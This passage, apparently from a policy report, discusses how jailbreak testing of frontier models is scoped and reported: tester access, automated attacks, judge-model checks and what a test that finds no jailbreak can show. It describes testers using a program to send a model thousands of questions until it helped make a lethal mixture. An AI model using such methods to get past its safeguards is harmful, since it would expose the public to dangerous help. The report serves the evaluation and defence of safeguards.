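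Extra access can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. According to OpenAI, some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to discover without UK AISI's access and expertise. A report should therefore state whether an ordinary customer could have found each jailbreak, and roughly how long that would take. A developer could reasonably launch a model with a flaw that can be found only by reading the monitoring system's reasoning, if the developer has good reason to think no outsider can read it.

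But few testers get this kind of access. If an outside firm tests a model for three days through only a chat window, the developer can't defend that test by pointing out that a government institute once saw its safeguard designs.

### Whether automation makes up for less time

Automated attacks let a small team make far more attempts than it could by hand. According to The Star, when a model refused to help UK AISI's testers make a lethal mixture, they used a program to send it thousands of questions until it did. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

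Developers use automation on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only Astra's own computing. That equals 1,000 GPUs running for just over eight days. An outside team could fit a search of this size into a two-week engagement if the developer supplied the computing power. Otherwise, it would have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own search.

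Automation doesn't yet remove the need for people. The gap that Nasr and colleagues found between automated search and human attackers dates from 2025 and has probably narrowed, but they also identified a problem that more computing doesn't solve. Attack programs need a score that measures their progress, and they sometimes raise it without breaking the defence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, therefore used the votes of three judge models to check every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggested.

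Attackers can automate too. If automation makes everyone ten times as fast, a 10-hour test has a 92 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak that used to take 40 hours on average. But if the testers still miss it, an attacker now needs only four hours on average to find it. Automation can therefore make short tests much better without making it any safer to skip longer ones.

### What a clean result can support

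A test can never show that a model has no jailbreaks. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most it can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But a serious attempt that fails is useful because it puts a rough lower limit on the effort an attacker would need.

In the exponential example, a 160-hour test would miss a jailbreak that takes an average of 53 hours to find only about 5 per cent of the time. A 160-hour test that finds no jailbreak is therefore good evidence that a similar attacker would need more than about 53 hours on average. A 10-hour test that finds none supports a minimum average of only about three hours, less than UK AISI's experts needed for the better-defended model in 2025. As a rule of thumb, the minimum average time that such a test supports is about one-third of the test's length.

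Readers can't apply even this rough rule if a developer writes only that "external experts found no universal jailbreaks". A more useful report might read: "Three specialists spent 160 hours in May attacking the version we released in June. They knew how our filters worked, and we switched off account bans. They found no method that worked on more than 5 of 50 cyberattack requests." This shows a customer or regulator how hard the testers tried, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

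The definition of success matters as much as the hours of testing. In the private testing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a cyber jailbreak only if it got the model to do things the company's policies forbid, and then assessed how much of the model's skill remained. This is sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code does little harm. But a model with "no qualifying jailbreaks" may still give some bad answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio used its own list of requests, and the answers Astra did give may have varied a lot in how dangerous they were.

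Clean results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to expire automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.
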